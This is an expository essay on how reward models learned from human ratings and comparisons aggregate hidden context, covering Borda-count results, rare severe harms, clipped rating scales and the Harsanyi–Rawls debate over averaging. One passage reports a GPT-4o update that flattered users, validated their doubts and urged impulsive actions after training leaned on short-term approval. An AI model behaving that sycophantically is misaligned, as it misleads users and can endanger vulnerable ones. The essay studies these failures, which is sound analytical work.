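# Maximizing average learned utility under hidden context, and the pessimistic alternatives

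## What does an agent maximize when its utility was learned from incomplete ratings?

A learned utility function assigns a number to each thing an agent could do. Its designers learn it from human judgements instead of writing it by hand, because people recognise good behaviour far more easily than they can specify it. Most doctors could read an answer to a patient's question and mark it, for example, but few could write down a formula for a good answer. The agent then searches for whatever scores highest, so what it pursues depends on what the scores measure. The raters usually knew, wanted or overlooked things that the function never receives as input.

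Chatbots trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are the most familiar case. RLHF trains a language model to score highly on a reward model, a learned function that scores replies in place of human judgement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the process into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preference data and fit the reward model to them, then adjust the language model by sampling replies and scoring them with the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer sequence called post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

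### Hidden context

An option a is something the agent can choose, such as an action or a reply. Hidden context z is anything that affects how good an option is, or how people rate it, but is not an input to the learned utility. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses a simple model in which utility is a function u(a, z) of both the option and the context, and contexts occur with fixed frequencies, given by the distribution D_z. The learned utility û(a) depends only on the option. It must give one number to an option that may be worth 10 in one context and 0 in another, so it implicitly applies some aggregation rule (a rule that turns an option's utilities across contexts into one score), even if nobody chose that rule.

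Context can be hidden in several ways. Sometimes the dataset leaves out a fact that the rater could see. For example, if people's preferences shift with the month and nobody records the date, the date is hidden context. More often, the raters differ and the designers pool their answers anonymously. A third source is a mixture of objectives. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains one set of judgements about which reply is more helpful and another about which is less harmful, and a reward model trained on both has no input indicating which question the rater was answering. Finally, raters make mistakes. In this case z is the error, and u(a, z) is the utility as the rater judged it on that occasion. Errors that scatter evenly around the truth cancel in an average, but a shared bias, such as a preference for long answers, does not.

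The model also assumes that the context is independent of the option, an assumption that real data often violate. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that a user's objective can shape both the prompts they write and the replies they pick. Siththaranjan and colleagues encountered this problem in HH-RLHF. Most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to elicit harmful behaviour, so a reward model could infer the objective from the prompt, and the team had to relabel half the data with GPT-3.5 to hide the context. When context and option are correlated, the learned score reflects the contexts in which people happened to rate that option, which may differ from those in which the agent will use it.

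### What least squares returns

Suppose that each rating reports u(a, z), and that the designer fits û by least squares, choosing the function with the smallest average squared distance from the ratings. With unlimited data and a flexible enough function, the fit can set each option's score on its own. Call that score s, and write m(a) for the option's mean utility: its utility averaged over hidden contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. The expected squared error for option a is

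average over z of (s − u(a, z))² = s² − 2·s·m(a) + average over z of u(a, z)²

The derivative with respect to s is 2s − 2m(a), which is zero only at s = m(a). The learned utility therefore converges to mean utility, which is Proposition A.2 of Siththaranjan and colleagues. Rearranging the same expression shows what drops out on the way:

expected squared error = (s − m(a))² + variance of u(a, z) over z

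The variance term measures how much the option's utility differs between contexts, and no choice of s changes it. This variation remains as error in the fit, and the score doesn't reflect it. To represent it, a designer would have to fit a distribution to each option instead of one number.

An agent that maximizes this û is risk-neutral: it ranks options by mean utility and ignores how widely utility varies around that mean. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. One reply is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, so the agent is indifferent between them. It would still be indifferent if the second reply were worth 103 to one half and −99 to the other.

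Hadfield-Menell (2023) presented a second toy case in the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, with options running from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, each option is worth its own number. From 0.8 upward, it is worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal chance, depending on a variable nobody recorded. Mean utility therefore equals the option's number across the whole range. An agent with a perfect regression fit picks option 1, which is worth 2 half the time and 0 the other half.

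The usual RLHF objective is reward minus a penalty (the KL divergence) for moving the distribution of replies away from that of the starting model. The penalty depends on how likely the starting model was to produce a reply, not on how the reply's utility varies between contexts, so with mean utility as the reward the objective remains risk-neutral about z. The penalty also doesn't make small errors in aggregation safe. Halpern and colleagues note that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap between two scores can move a large amount of probability from one reply to the other.

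### What comparisons return

Reward models typically learn from comparisons instead of ratings. Raters see two replies and pick the better one, partly because developers have worried that numerical ratings are noisy and hard to calibrate between people. Developers then fit a Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one reply beats another is an S-shaped function of the difference between their scores.

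Theorem 3.1 of Siththaranjan and colleagues shows that, with hidden context, the scores fitted by this procedure rank options by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the other options. The scores do not in general recover mean utility. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which makes each option's average predicted win rate equal to its average observed win rate, its Borda count. The same increasing function turns every score into a predicted win rate, so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Like the regression result, this assumes unlimited data and a score for each option that can be set independently.

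Proposition 3.5 puts the two kinds of learning side by side:

mean utility of a = average over z of u(a, z)

Borda count of a = average over z of F_z(u(a, z))

Here F_z(x) is the share of options whose utility in context z lies below x, with ties counting half. Learning from comparisons thus amounts to replacing each utility with its rank within the context and averaging those ranks. The best option in a context gets the same rank however large its lead. If utilities within a context roughly follow a bell curve, F_z is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so extreme utilities carry less weight than they do in the mean utility.

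The paper's proof of Proposition 3.3 contains a case small enough to check by hand:

| Option | Utility in 60% of contexts | In 30% | In 10% | Mean utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

Option A has by far the highest mean utility and beats each of the others in 60 percent of contexts. But B has the highest Borda count, because it beats C in 90 percent of contexts while A beats C in only 60 percent. The Borda count uses only rankings, so A's utility of 10 counts the same as any other first place.

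In Hadfield-Menell's toy case, the score learned from comparisons peaks just below 0.8, before the noisy region starts. Proposition 3.5 gives a Borda count of about 0.9 at that peak and about 0.55 at option 1. The agent avoids the gamble here because the method ignores how large the win is, not because it is cautious. The method also ignores the size of a loss, so a catastrophe counts only as last place.

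Fitting the comparisons better cannot recover information they don't contain. For Theorem 3.4, Siththaranjan and colleagues take two equally common contexts and an option worth 0 in both. A rival option worth 3 in one context and −1 in the other is better on average, and a rival worth 1 and −3 is worse. Raters split evenly in both cases, so no algorithm can use comparisons alone to tell the two rivals apart. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) bounds the resulting loss. It describes the single reward model as the utility of a "mythical user" and compares the average utility that RLHF achieves with the best achievable average. In the worst case, the best average exceeds RLHF's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. With one comparison per person, every method falls short by a factor of about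 half that size on some population. These are worst cases over all possible populations, and typical losses could be much smaller.

The Borda count and average utility often rank options the same way. Theorem 3.2 guarantees this when the hidden context adds noise that is independent across options and has the same distribution for each, under a mild condition on the distribution's shape. Rater inattention plausibly meets these conditions, but differences in what people need do not, because they help some options and hurt others. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) reports a case where the rankings differ, using a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The paper treats the four possible answers as options and political leaning as the context. The Borda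 count ranked first an answer that was only the second or third preference of each group, while average utility ranked "not at all likely" first. The group utilities were estimated from an assumed model of choice, so the example shows that the rankings can differ on realistic data but gives little evidence about which one is right.

Shirali and colleagues also show that the Borda count, unlike mean utility, depends on which replies the designers sampled. In one case they construct, raising a third reply's share of the sample from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the other two, even though nobody's utilities change.

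### The college-grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues' motivating example is a company whose chatbot helps high-school students with college admissions. The company asks users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather read something else, but low-income students depend on the information to see how they can afford college.

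Suppose 80 percent of users are high-income, the paper's illustrative figure, and that mentioning the grant lowers a high-income student's utility by 1 and raises a low-income student's by 20, compared with leaving it out. These utilities are invented. The mean utility of mentioning the grant is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, against 0 for leaving it out, so an agent that maximizes the average mentions it. An agent trained on comparisons leaves it out, because the reply with the grant wins only 20 percent of them. If the benefit to each low-income student were 200, the mean would rise to 39.2, but the share of wins would still be 20 percent. Because there are four high-income users for each low-income one, averaging favours the low-income minority whenever their benefit exceeds 4, even though most users would prefer that the grant be left out.

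Regression has this advantage when it is fitted to true utilities, and actual ratings differ from those. Developers do train reward models by regression. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) fitted one by squared error to human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. It scored 93.0 on the RewardBench benchmark, while Bradley-Terry models trained from scratch on matched data scored between 91.5 and 92.7. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports a large advantage for regression on the same collection of replies, across many base models. However, neither comparison tests whether the model neglects a minority, and the grant example comes out differently on a scale of 0 to 4. If every high-income student rates the grant reply one point below the alternative, low-income students can rate it at most four points above, which only produces a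 tie because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

Data cleaning can remove dissenting ratings altogether. Wang and colleagues collected three to five preference judgements for most tasks, averaged the three most similar, and discarded tasks where even those lay more than two points apart. They adopted the procedure from the earlier HelpSteer2 ratings, and it raised a standard measure of agreement between raters from 0.489 to 0.843. This is sensible if disagreement is error, but if it comes from hidden context, the procedure discards the rating of a lone low-income student on a panel of five as an outlier, and the fit converges to the average over everyone else.

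Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that a reply rated 5 out of 5 is not necessarily five times as good as one rated 1, and that a critical correction and a stylistic polish both count as the same "win" in a comparison. To measure how much better one reply is than another, they collected more than 25,000 judgements of how much raters would pay for the better of two replies (no money changed hands). They fitted a reward to these amounts by squared error and maximized the mean reward. On held-out data, the fitted reward's squared error in predicting the amounts was 56 percent smaller than that of a model trained on comparisons. This is decent evidence that people can report how strongly they prefer a reply and that comparisons lose this information. Money has a drawback as a measure of utility between people, because in the grant case the student who most needs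 the information is likely to be the one who can pay least for it.

Even with perfect ratings, maximizing average utility does not always favor the minority. Suppose that, with the same 80 and 20 percent split, a change to the chatbot raises each high-income student's utility by 1 and lowers each low-income student's by 3. The mean effect is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the agent adopts the change. A minority with intense preferences can also prevail when it should not, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". If one rater in a hundred assigns a reply a value of 1,000 and the other ninety-nine each lose 5 by it, its mean utility is about 5, so the agent prefers it to silence, which has a utility of 0. Regression gives the 1,000 the same weight whether it reflects desperate need, fanaticism or a typing error.

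## When does the highest average conceal a severe harm?

An agent that maximizes mean utility can choose an option that badly hurts a few people, as a small example shows. Suppose a chatbot is asked about the usual dose of a common painkiller and can reply in three ways. Direct states the full dose and nothing else. Cautious suggests a lower dose and tells the user to check with a pharmacist. Decline gives no answer. The hidden context is the user's health. In ordinary contexts the user is healthy. In sensitive contexts the user has a condition that makes the drug worrying but not unsafe, and the warning puts some of them off treatment they need. In dangerous contexts the user has a liver disease that makes the usual dose harmful. The utilities are invented:

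| Option | Ordinary (95%) | Sensitive (4%) | Dangerous (1%) | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 10 | −400 | 5.9 |
| Cautious | 6 | 4 | −20 | 5.66 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent picks Direct. Among 10,000 users, 9,900 are better off with Direct than with Cautious, by 4 or 6 points each, and 100 are worse off by 380 each. The gains add up to 40,400 and the losses to 38,000. The agent would keep picking Direct until the harm in dangerous contexts reached 424, where the two means are equal. If Cautious were not an option, the agent would pick Direct until the harm reached 990, because the only alternative is worth 0. An agent trained on comparisons would pick Direct however large the harm, because the Borda count reflects only that Direct wins in 99 percent of contexts.

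### The break-even condition

The same arithmetic works for any two options where one is better most of the time and worse in a rare context. Let p be the probability of the rare context, g the riskier option's average extra gain outside it, and L its extra loss inside it. The riskier option's mean is higher by

(1 − p)·g − p·L

which is positive when

L / g < (1 − p) / p

At p = 1%, the right-hand side is 99, so the agent accepts an extra loss of up to 99 times the extra gain. In the example, g is 40,400 / 9,900, or about 4.08, and L is 380, so L/g is about 93, just under the limit. The limit rises as the context gets rarer, from 9 at p = 10% to 999 at p = 0.1% and 9,999 at p = 0.01%.

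An agent that maximizes the mean counts rare harms. If Cautious were worth 10 in the ordinary and sensitive contexts, g would be zero and the agent would prefer Cautious to Direct. The agent chooses an action that risks severe harm only when the safer action has lower utility in the common contexts and the harm is rare enough that this loss outweighs it on average.

The choice depends on p as much as on the size of the harm, and p is often harder to know. If dangerous contexts made up 1.07 percent of cases instead of 1 percent, with the other two kinds of context in the same proportion to each other, Cautious would have the higher mean. Few designers could measure the frequency of an unrecorded health condition that precisely.

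So far the utilities and frequencies have been the true ones. A learned utility relies on estimates of them from ratings, which often make Direct look better than it is.

### Rating scales have ends

Suppose raters score replies from −10 to 10. If they think that in a dangerous context Direct is worth −400 and Cautious is worth −20, the lowest score they can give either is −10. The average ratings are then 9.8 for Direct and 5.76 for Cautious. Direct's lead grows from 0.24 to 4.04 because both replies get the same score in the dangerous context, where their true values differ most. If Direct were worth −1,000 in that context, the average ratings would be the same, but its true mean would be −0.1, which is worse than giving no answer.

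On a scale of width W, the riskier option can score at most W points below the safer one in the rare, dangerous context. If that context has probability p, the riskier option is certain to have the higher average when its average lead in the other contexts exceeds W·p / (1 − p), even if it gets the lowest possible rating in the dangerous one. When p is 1 percent, this threshold is about 0.2 points on a scale from −10 to 10, and about 0.06 on a seven-point scale, which spans six points.

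Stretching the scale creates a different problem if it has few steps. Seven evenly spaced points from −400 to 10 are about 68 apart. Raters who chose the nearest point would give the top mark to every outcome in the table except Direct's −400. Direct would lose, but Cautious and Decline would tie, because the steps would be too coarse to reflect how much more useful an answer is than a refusal.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) describes agents trained on 57 Atari games and gives evidence that clipping rewards changes what an agent does. An earlier agent, DQN, had clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 so that one set of training parameters would work for all games. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost at least 100, but after clipping both are worth 1. The agent trained on clipped rewards did not favor ghosts over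 pellets. An agent trained on rescaled rewards, which keep their proportions, learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

Clipping sometimes helped. In Time Pilot, the agent with rescaled rewards rushed to shoot a valuable mothership, while the agent with clipped rewards shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the agents' short planning horizon. Across all 57 games, the agent with rescaled rewards did at least as well in 32, and the median difference was only 0.4 percent. These games mostly test large gains rather than rare disasters, but clipping hides the size of both in the same way. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes clipping as making rewards partially observable, since the agent can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. Rescaling works in a game because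 the true score is still on record, but it can't recover a −400 that a rater had to enter as −10.

The ends of a rating scale don't often limit human raters. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) estimated that they limited about one judgement in ten when crowd workers rated search results from 0 to 100. That is reassuring for typical judgements, but the affected ratings could still include all the dangerous cases. If dangerous contexts make up one case in a hundred, the ends of the scale could distort the rating of every one and still affect few ratings overall.

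### Rare contexts go missing

Now suppose the scale is unlimited and 100 raters, drawn at random, each score all three replies for their own situation. The probability that none of them is in a dangerous context is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37 percent. The agent's choice depends on how many such raters the sample happens to contain:

| Dangerous cases in 100 | Probability | Average for Direct | Average for Cautious | Choice |
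|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 10 | about 5.9 | Direct |
| 1 | 37% | 5.9 | about 5.7 | Direct |
| 2 or more | 26% | 1.8 or less | about 5.4 or less | Cautious |

Over many datasets, Direct's average rating equals its true mean of 5.9. But a designer usually has only one dataset, and the most common errors are too favourable, while a minority are far too harsh. If the harm were 1,000, Direct would rank last by true mean, yet its average rating would still be a perfect 10 in 37 percent of datasets.

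If the dangerous context accounts for one rating in a hundred, it takes 299 ratings to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one from that context. At one in a thousand, it takes about 3,000. Preference datasets are larger than that in total, but they spread their ratings over many prompts. A panel of five raters, as in Wang and colleagues' data, has about a 95 percent chance of including nobody from a context with a frequency of 1 percent. A reward model pools what it learns from similar replies, so the chance of detecting the danger depends on how many ratings of similar replies come from people in the dangerous context.

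Small samples are also common in research on learning from ratings. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people each gave 100 ratings to clips of a simulated robot in one or two tasks. Some assigned only one clip to certain rating classes, leaving a single example for learning what that rating means to that person. Agents trained on the human ratings still did nearly as well as those trained on simulated ratings, but neither task tests for rare, severe harm.

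Drug regulators have long faced the same problem of detecting rare harms in limited data. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline on drugs for long-term use in conditions that aren't life-threatening, treats a year without a serious adverse event among 100 patients as reasonable assurance that the true rate is at most 3 percent. This matches the calculation above, because at a rate of 3 percent there is only about a 5 percent chance of seeing no events in 100 patients. Under the guideline, regulators anticipate about 1,500 patients in total and do not expect them to reveal the pattern of events rarer than one in a thousand. At a rate of exactly one in a thousand, there is a 22 percent chance that none of the 1,500 patients would have the event. The guideline also says that larger studies may be necessary when the drug's benefit is small or when similar drugs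 have caused a specific serious harm. A learned utility that outputs one number does not show which harms its data were too few to detect.

More ratings help only if raters know when the context is dangerous. Often they judge a reply without knowing who it is for. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for advice on health and personal finance. They collected replies from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had professionals write profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. Another language model, o3, rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for each profile. For the generic user, the replies scored about 5 ("safe"). The same replies scored 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for those with high vulnerability.

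The team also tested whether users could close the gap by saying more about themselves. Adding up to five personal facts to each prompt did not fully close it, whether the facts were those users said they would disclose or those professionals thought relevant to safety. The exact scores deserve little weight because they depend on the judge and its instructions, and the team did not formally validate the judge against human experts. However, the drop for highly vulnerable users appeared with all three chatbots and in both subjects. If human raters also assume a typical user, collecting more of their ratings would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error caused by that assumption.

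Users can also rate a response before it harms them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour among the safety concerns. The company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, the usual evaluations and small user tests gave no warning, and the company went ahead because the test results were positive. The episode shows that a developer can collect approval on a large scale and still miss more important effects, though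 it doesn't establish that a good average hid severe harm to a few users.

### When everyone shares the penalty

Some harms are bad for every user, and a single learned utility can handle these much better. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, consider a crowd whose members want different things but agree on what is unsafe. An option in their setting is a trajectory, a sequence of T steps in which an agent takes an action in some state. Their Theorem 4.2 assumes that:

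- each user's reward for a step is a personal part, which depends on the hidden context, plus a shared part, which does not;
- the shared part is −K for every state and action in a fixed unsafe set, and 0 for all others;
- K is greater than 2·T·M, where M is the largest absolute value of any user's personal reward for a single step;
- the designer fits one reward model to unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories.

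The proof also uses the Borda count result, so it assumes that comparisons are error-free and that each trajectory's score can be set independently. Under these conditions, every trajectory without an unsafe step gets a higher learned score than every trajectory with one.

A safe trajectory is worth at least −T·M to any user. An unsafe one is worth at most T·M − K, which is lower because K exceeds 2·T·M. Every user therefore prefers the safe trajectory, so it also has the higher Borda count. For a single reply with personal tastes between −10 and 10, any shared penalty above 20 is enough to guarantee this.

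An option that is better for every user also has the higher mean utility. Clipping ratings to a limited scale can then produce a tie but can't place an unsafe option above a safe one, and leaving some contexts out of the sample doesn't change the order because all users agree. The three-option example differs because the −400 depends on the hidden context. Direct is dangerous for one user in a hundred and the best reply for the rest, so the ratings don't contain a penalty common to all users.

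Even under the theorem's conditions, the learned utility may favour the majority's tastes. Theorem 4.3 shows that if one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the learned ranking matches that group's ranking completely. With three options, a share above two-thirds is always enough. The safe options still rank above the unsafe ones, but the minority has no influence on the order of the safe ones.

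Ranking actions correctly also doesn't guarantee safe behaviour once a designer combines the learned utility with another objective. Lin and Brown added the learned utility to the reward for a new task in six simulated robot environments, using a range of weights. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the combined agents committed on average 45 percent as many safety violations as agents trained on the task reward alone. With balanced data, the figure was 35 percent. The comparisons showed that unsafe actions are worse, but not how much worse, so the result depended heavily on the chosen weight. Another method learned separate behaviours from the crowd and used the task reward only to choose among them. With the unbalanced data, it cut violations to 3 or 4 percent while earning about 91 percent of the task reward of an agent that knew the true safety penalty.

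All the preferences in these experiments came from known reward functions, not from people, and violations increased when the researchers randomly flipped some labels. It is still unknown whether human raters agree closely enough for the theorem to apply. Lin and Brown also discuss users who count the same things as harmful but tolerate different amounts of them. These users all reject a trajectory only when it exceeds the most permissive user's limit. Users may come close to sharing a penalty for toxic language, but they do not share one for the financial and medical harms that Kempermann and colleagues studied, because the same advice can be safe for one user and dangerous for another.

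## If utility is measured correctly, is maximizing its average a mistake?

Clipped ratings and missing contexts make Direct look better than it is. But even when every number in the painkiller example is correct, Direct has a higher mean than Cautious, 5.9 against 5.66. Many people would still want the agent to choose Cautious. Decision theorists have a strong reply, which is that if the numbers are utilities in their sense, they already include the caution that the harm calls for, and an agent that adds more is making a mistake.

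### Utilities that come from gambles

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from choices among gambles. A gamble here is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms for ranking gambles:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, at least one is as good as the other.
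- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then mixing the same chance of C into both leaves the first mixture better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture of them is worse than B.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms ranks gambles by their expected utility on some scale. One such scale assigns 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. Any other outcome has utility u if the person is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability u and the worst otherwise.

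If a gamble yields x half the time and y the other half, then by Independence the person can swap x and y for the gambles that match them. Only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the total chance of the best is half of u(x) plus half of u(y). A larger chance of the best outcome is always better, so the person ranks gambles by this total, which is the average utility. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the rankings unchanged, so the zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary.

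Suppose the numbers in the painkiller example came from one user's choices among gambles, with relief worth 10, no answer worth 0 and liver damage worth −400. This user is indifferent between no answer and a gamble between relief and liver damage in which the chance of damage is 10 in 410, or about 2.4 percent. A more cautious user, who would accept a chance of at most 0.5 percent, has a utility of −1,990 for the damage, and Direct's mean falls to about −10. Because the utilities already reflect the user's caution, an agent that maximizes their mean does what the user would do without knowing their own health. If the agent also penalized the spread of the utilities, it would be more cautious than the user is.

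### Harsanyi's theorem

Often the hidden context is which of many people the agent is serving, and then the average sets one person's losses against another's gains. The economist John Harsanyi argued that the same axioms justify this. The theorem that Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved has three premises, given here in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version:

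- The ranking of gambles by how good they are for any one person satisfies the four axioms.
- The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall satisfies them too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this ex-ante Pareto.

From these premises it follows that the overall value of an outcome is a weighted sum of people's utilities. The proof is short for two people, Ann and Bob. Set each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, and write V(a, b) for the overall value when Ann's utility is a and Bob's is b, with V(0, 0) = 0. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann a and Bob b, and tails gives both of them 0. In the second, heads gives Ann a and Bob 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Bob b. Ann has an even chance of a in both, and Bob has an even chance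 of b in both. By ex-ante Pareto, the two tosses are equally good:

½·V(a, b) + ½·V(0, 0) = ½·V(a, 0) + ½·V(0, b)

so V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b). Now hold Bob at 0. Only Ann's outcome varies, so the overall ranking must match hers. She is indifferent between a for certain and a chance a of her best outcome, which means that V(a, 0) = a·V(1, 0). The same reasoning for Bob gives

V(a, b) = a·V(1, 0) + b·V(0, 1)

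The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur alongside any outcome for Bob. Harsanyi's original version used a weaker third premise, that if two gambles are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall. Mongin (1994) states the conclusion of Harsanyi's version as a weighted sum plus a constant, where some of the weights could be negative.

The theorem doesn't determine the size of the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk obtain equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which swapping two people's levels of well-being leaves the result just as good. For a fixed population, an equally weighted sum ranks options in the same order as the mean. A learned utility's weights are less deliberate and depend on how many ratings each group supplies and how widely each rater spreads their scores.

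The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to the design of an AI's utility function and argues against adding a separate term for equality. It argues that people's intuitions about sharing goods are a poor guide to sharing utility. A second loaf of bread does less for a person than the first, but a second unit of utility is by definition worth as much as the first.

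### Rawls's reply

Harsanyi also had a more direct argument. Someone choosing between two societies, with an equal chance of taking each person's place in the chosen one, would maximize expected utility by picking the society with the higher average utility. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) but reached a different conclusion. In his "original position", people agree on principles of justice without knowing their own social position or talents. Rawls argued that they would judge institutions by how the worst-off person fares, a standard he called the difference principle.

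Rawls objected to assigning equal probabilities, or any others, without evidence for them. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, replied with an example of two free bets. One pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election, and the other pays $100 if the candidate loses. Anyone who picks the first acts as if the candidate's chance of winning is at least one half, and anyone who picks the second acts as if it is at most one half. Similarly, a person who always plans for the worst case acts as if its probability were close to 1, and would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a poor one in New York because the flight to Chicago might crash.

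The bets show that any one choice fits some probability, but it takes the axioms to show that a person's choices together must fit a single one. Some alternatives drop that requirement, including maxmin expected utility, which ranks options by their lowest mean utility over a set of plausible probabilities. For hidden contexts, Rawls's objection applies only when nobody knows how common the contexts are. This matters in the painkiller example, where a slightly higher frequency of the dangerous context would reverse the choice.

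Rawls also argued that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities express people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi answered that they measure how much things matter to people. On his view, someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 does so because $1,000 matters at least a thousand times as much to them as $5. This is plausible for someone with an urgent debt, but some people enjoy or dread gambling itself, and we can't tell from someone's choices alone which explanation is right.

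Harsanyi's best counterexample to the difference principle involves no gambling. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy. The second has terminal cancer, and the drug would prolong their life by a few months. The difference principle requires giving the drug to the second patient, who is worse off. Rawls responded that his criterion applies to the basic institutions of a society, not to decisions on the scale of a doctor's practice. Harsanyi pointed out that a health service faces the same choice for hundreds of thousands of patients.

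In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) also distinguished his standard of fairness from the worst-case rule for choice under uncertainty, calling them "two very different things". This weakens the Chicago example, which concerns only the rule for uncertainty, but it doesn't weaken the antibiotic example. Rawls also argued that people should agree only to terms they could keep whoever they turn out to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, people in the original position also consider whether those who live under the principles would willingly support them. A user with liver disease could hardly support an agent that always picks Direct. But Harsanyi used the same kind of argument against Rawls, arguing that the otherwise healthy patient would have just as good a complaint against whoever agreed to the difference principle.

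*A Theory of Justice* therefore makes a stronger case that averaging needs a defence than that the worst-case rule, maximin, is correct. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* similarly finds the argument for maximin uncompelling, but holds that the sum of utilities is only one of many functions that morality might require people to maximize.

### Diamond and fair chances

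The economist Peter Diamond's 1967 comment on Harsanyi's paper challenged the second premise. Suppose Ann and Bob both need a medicine, but there is only one dose, and giving it to either would be equally good. One policy is to give it to Ann whatever happens. The other is to toss a coin and give it to Ann on heads and Bob on tails. Ann gets the dose under both policies if the coin lands heads, and the outcomes are equally good if it lands tails, so Independence implies that the policies are equally good. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

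Defenders of Independence can reply that this description of the outcomes is incomplete. If going without is worse for Bob when nobody considered him than when he lost a fair draw, the two policies no longer lead to equally good outcomes, and preferring the coin is consistent with the axiom. But utility then depends on how the agent made its choice, which a rater who sees a single reply cannot score. Another reply is that the coin's value disappears once it lands, because if Bob loses, he has the same reason as before to ask for a toss.

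Lotteries would do little for fairness in the painkiller example. Direct harms only people with the liver disease, so randomizing cannot move any of the harm onto healthy users. The agent could give each ill user a chance of receiving Cautious, but only by also giving some healthy users the less useful reply. A designer who worries about ill users could help them more directly by giving their losses more weight.

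### Utility and welfare

Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it establishes utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another when it contains more total well-being. The theorem concerns von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which need not be proportional to well-being.

Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If Ann and Bob each have a well-being of 5, their utilities add up to 4.47. If Ann has 10 and Bob has 0, the sum is 3.16, although total well-being is still 10. Harsanyi's conclusion holds, since the better outcome has the larger sum of utilities. The square root gives priority to gains for people who are badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk emphasize that it also gives priority, within one life, to gains in the outcomes where that person is badly off. A person with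 this utility function prefers a well-being of 5 for certain to an even chance of 10 or 0. Under Harsanyi's premises, the same utility function determines both the right degree of caution about one's own well-being and the right degree of concern about inequality between people.

Philosophers have tried to close the gap between utility and well-being in several ways:

- Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider Bernoulli's hypothesis, that a gamble is better for a person exactly when it gives them more expected well-being. It implies that a coin toss for double or nothing is as good for someone as keeping what they have, which they concede looks implausible. In its favour, they observe that Harsanyi's premises and impartiality force everyone to share one attitude to risk, and that neutrality is the most symmetrical candidate. This seems a thin reason to accept the coin toss.
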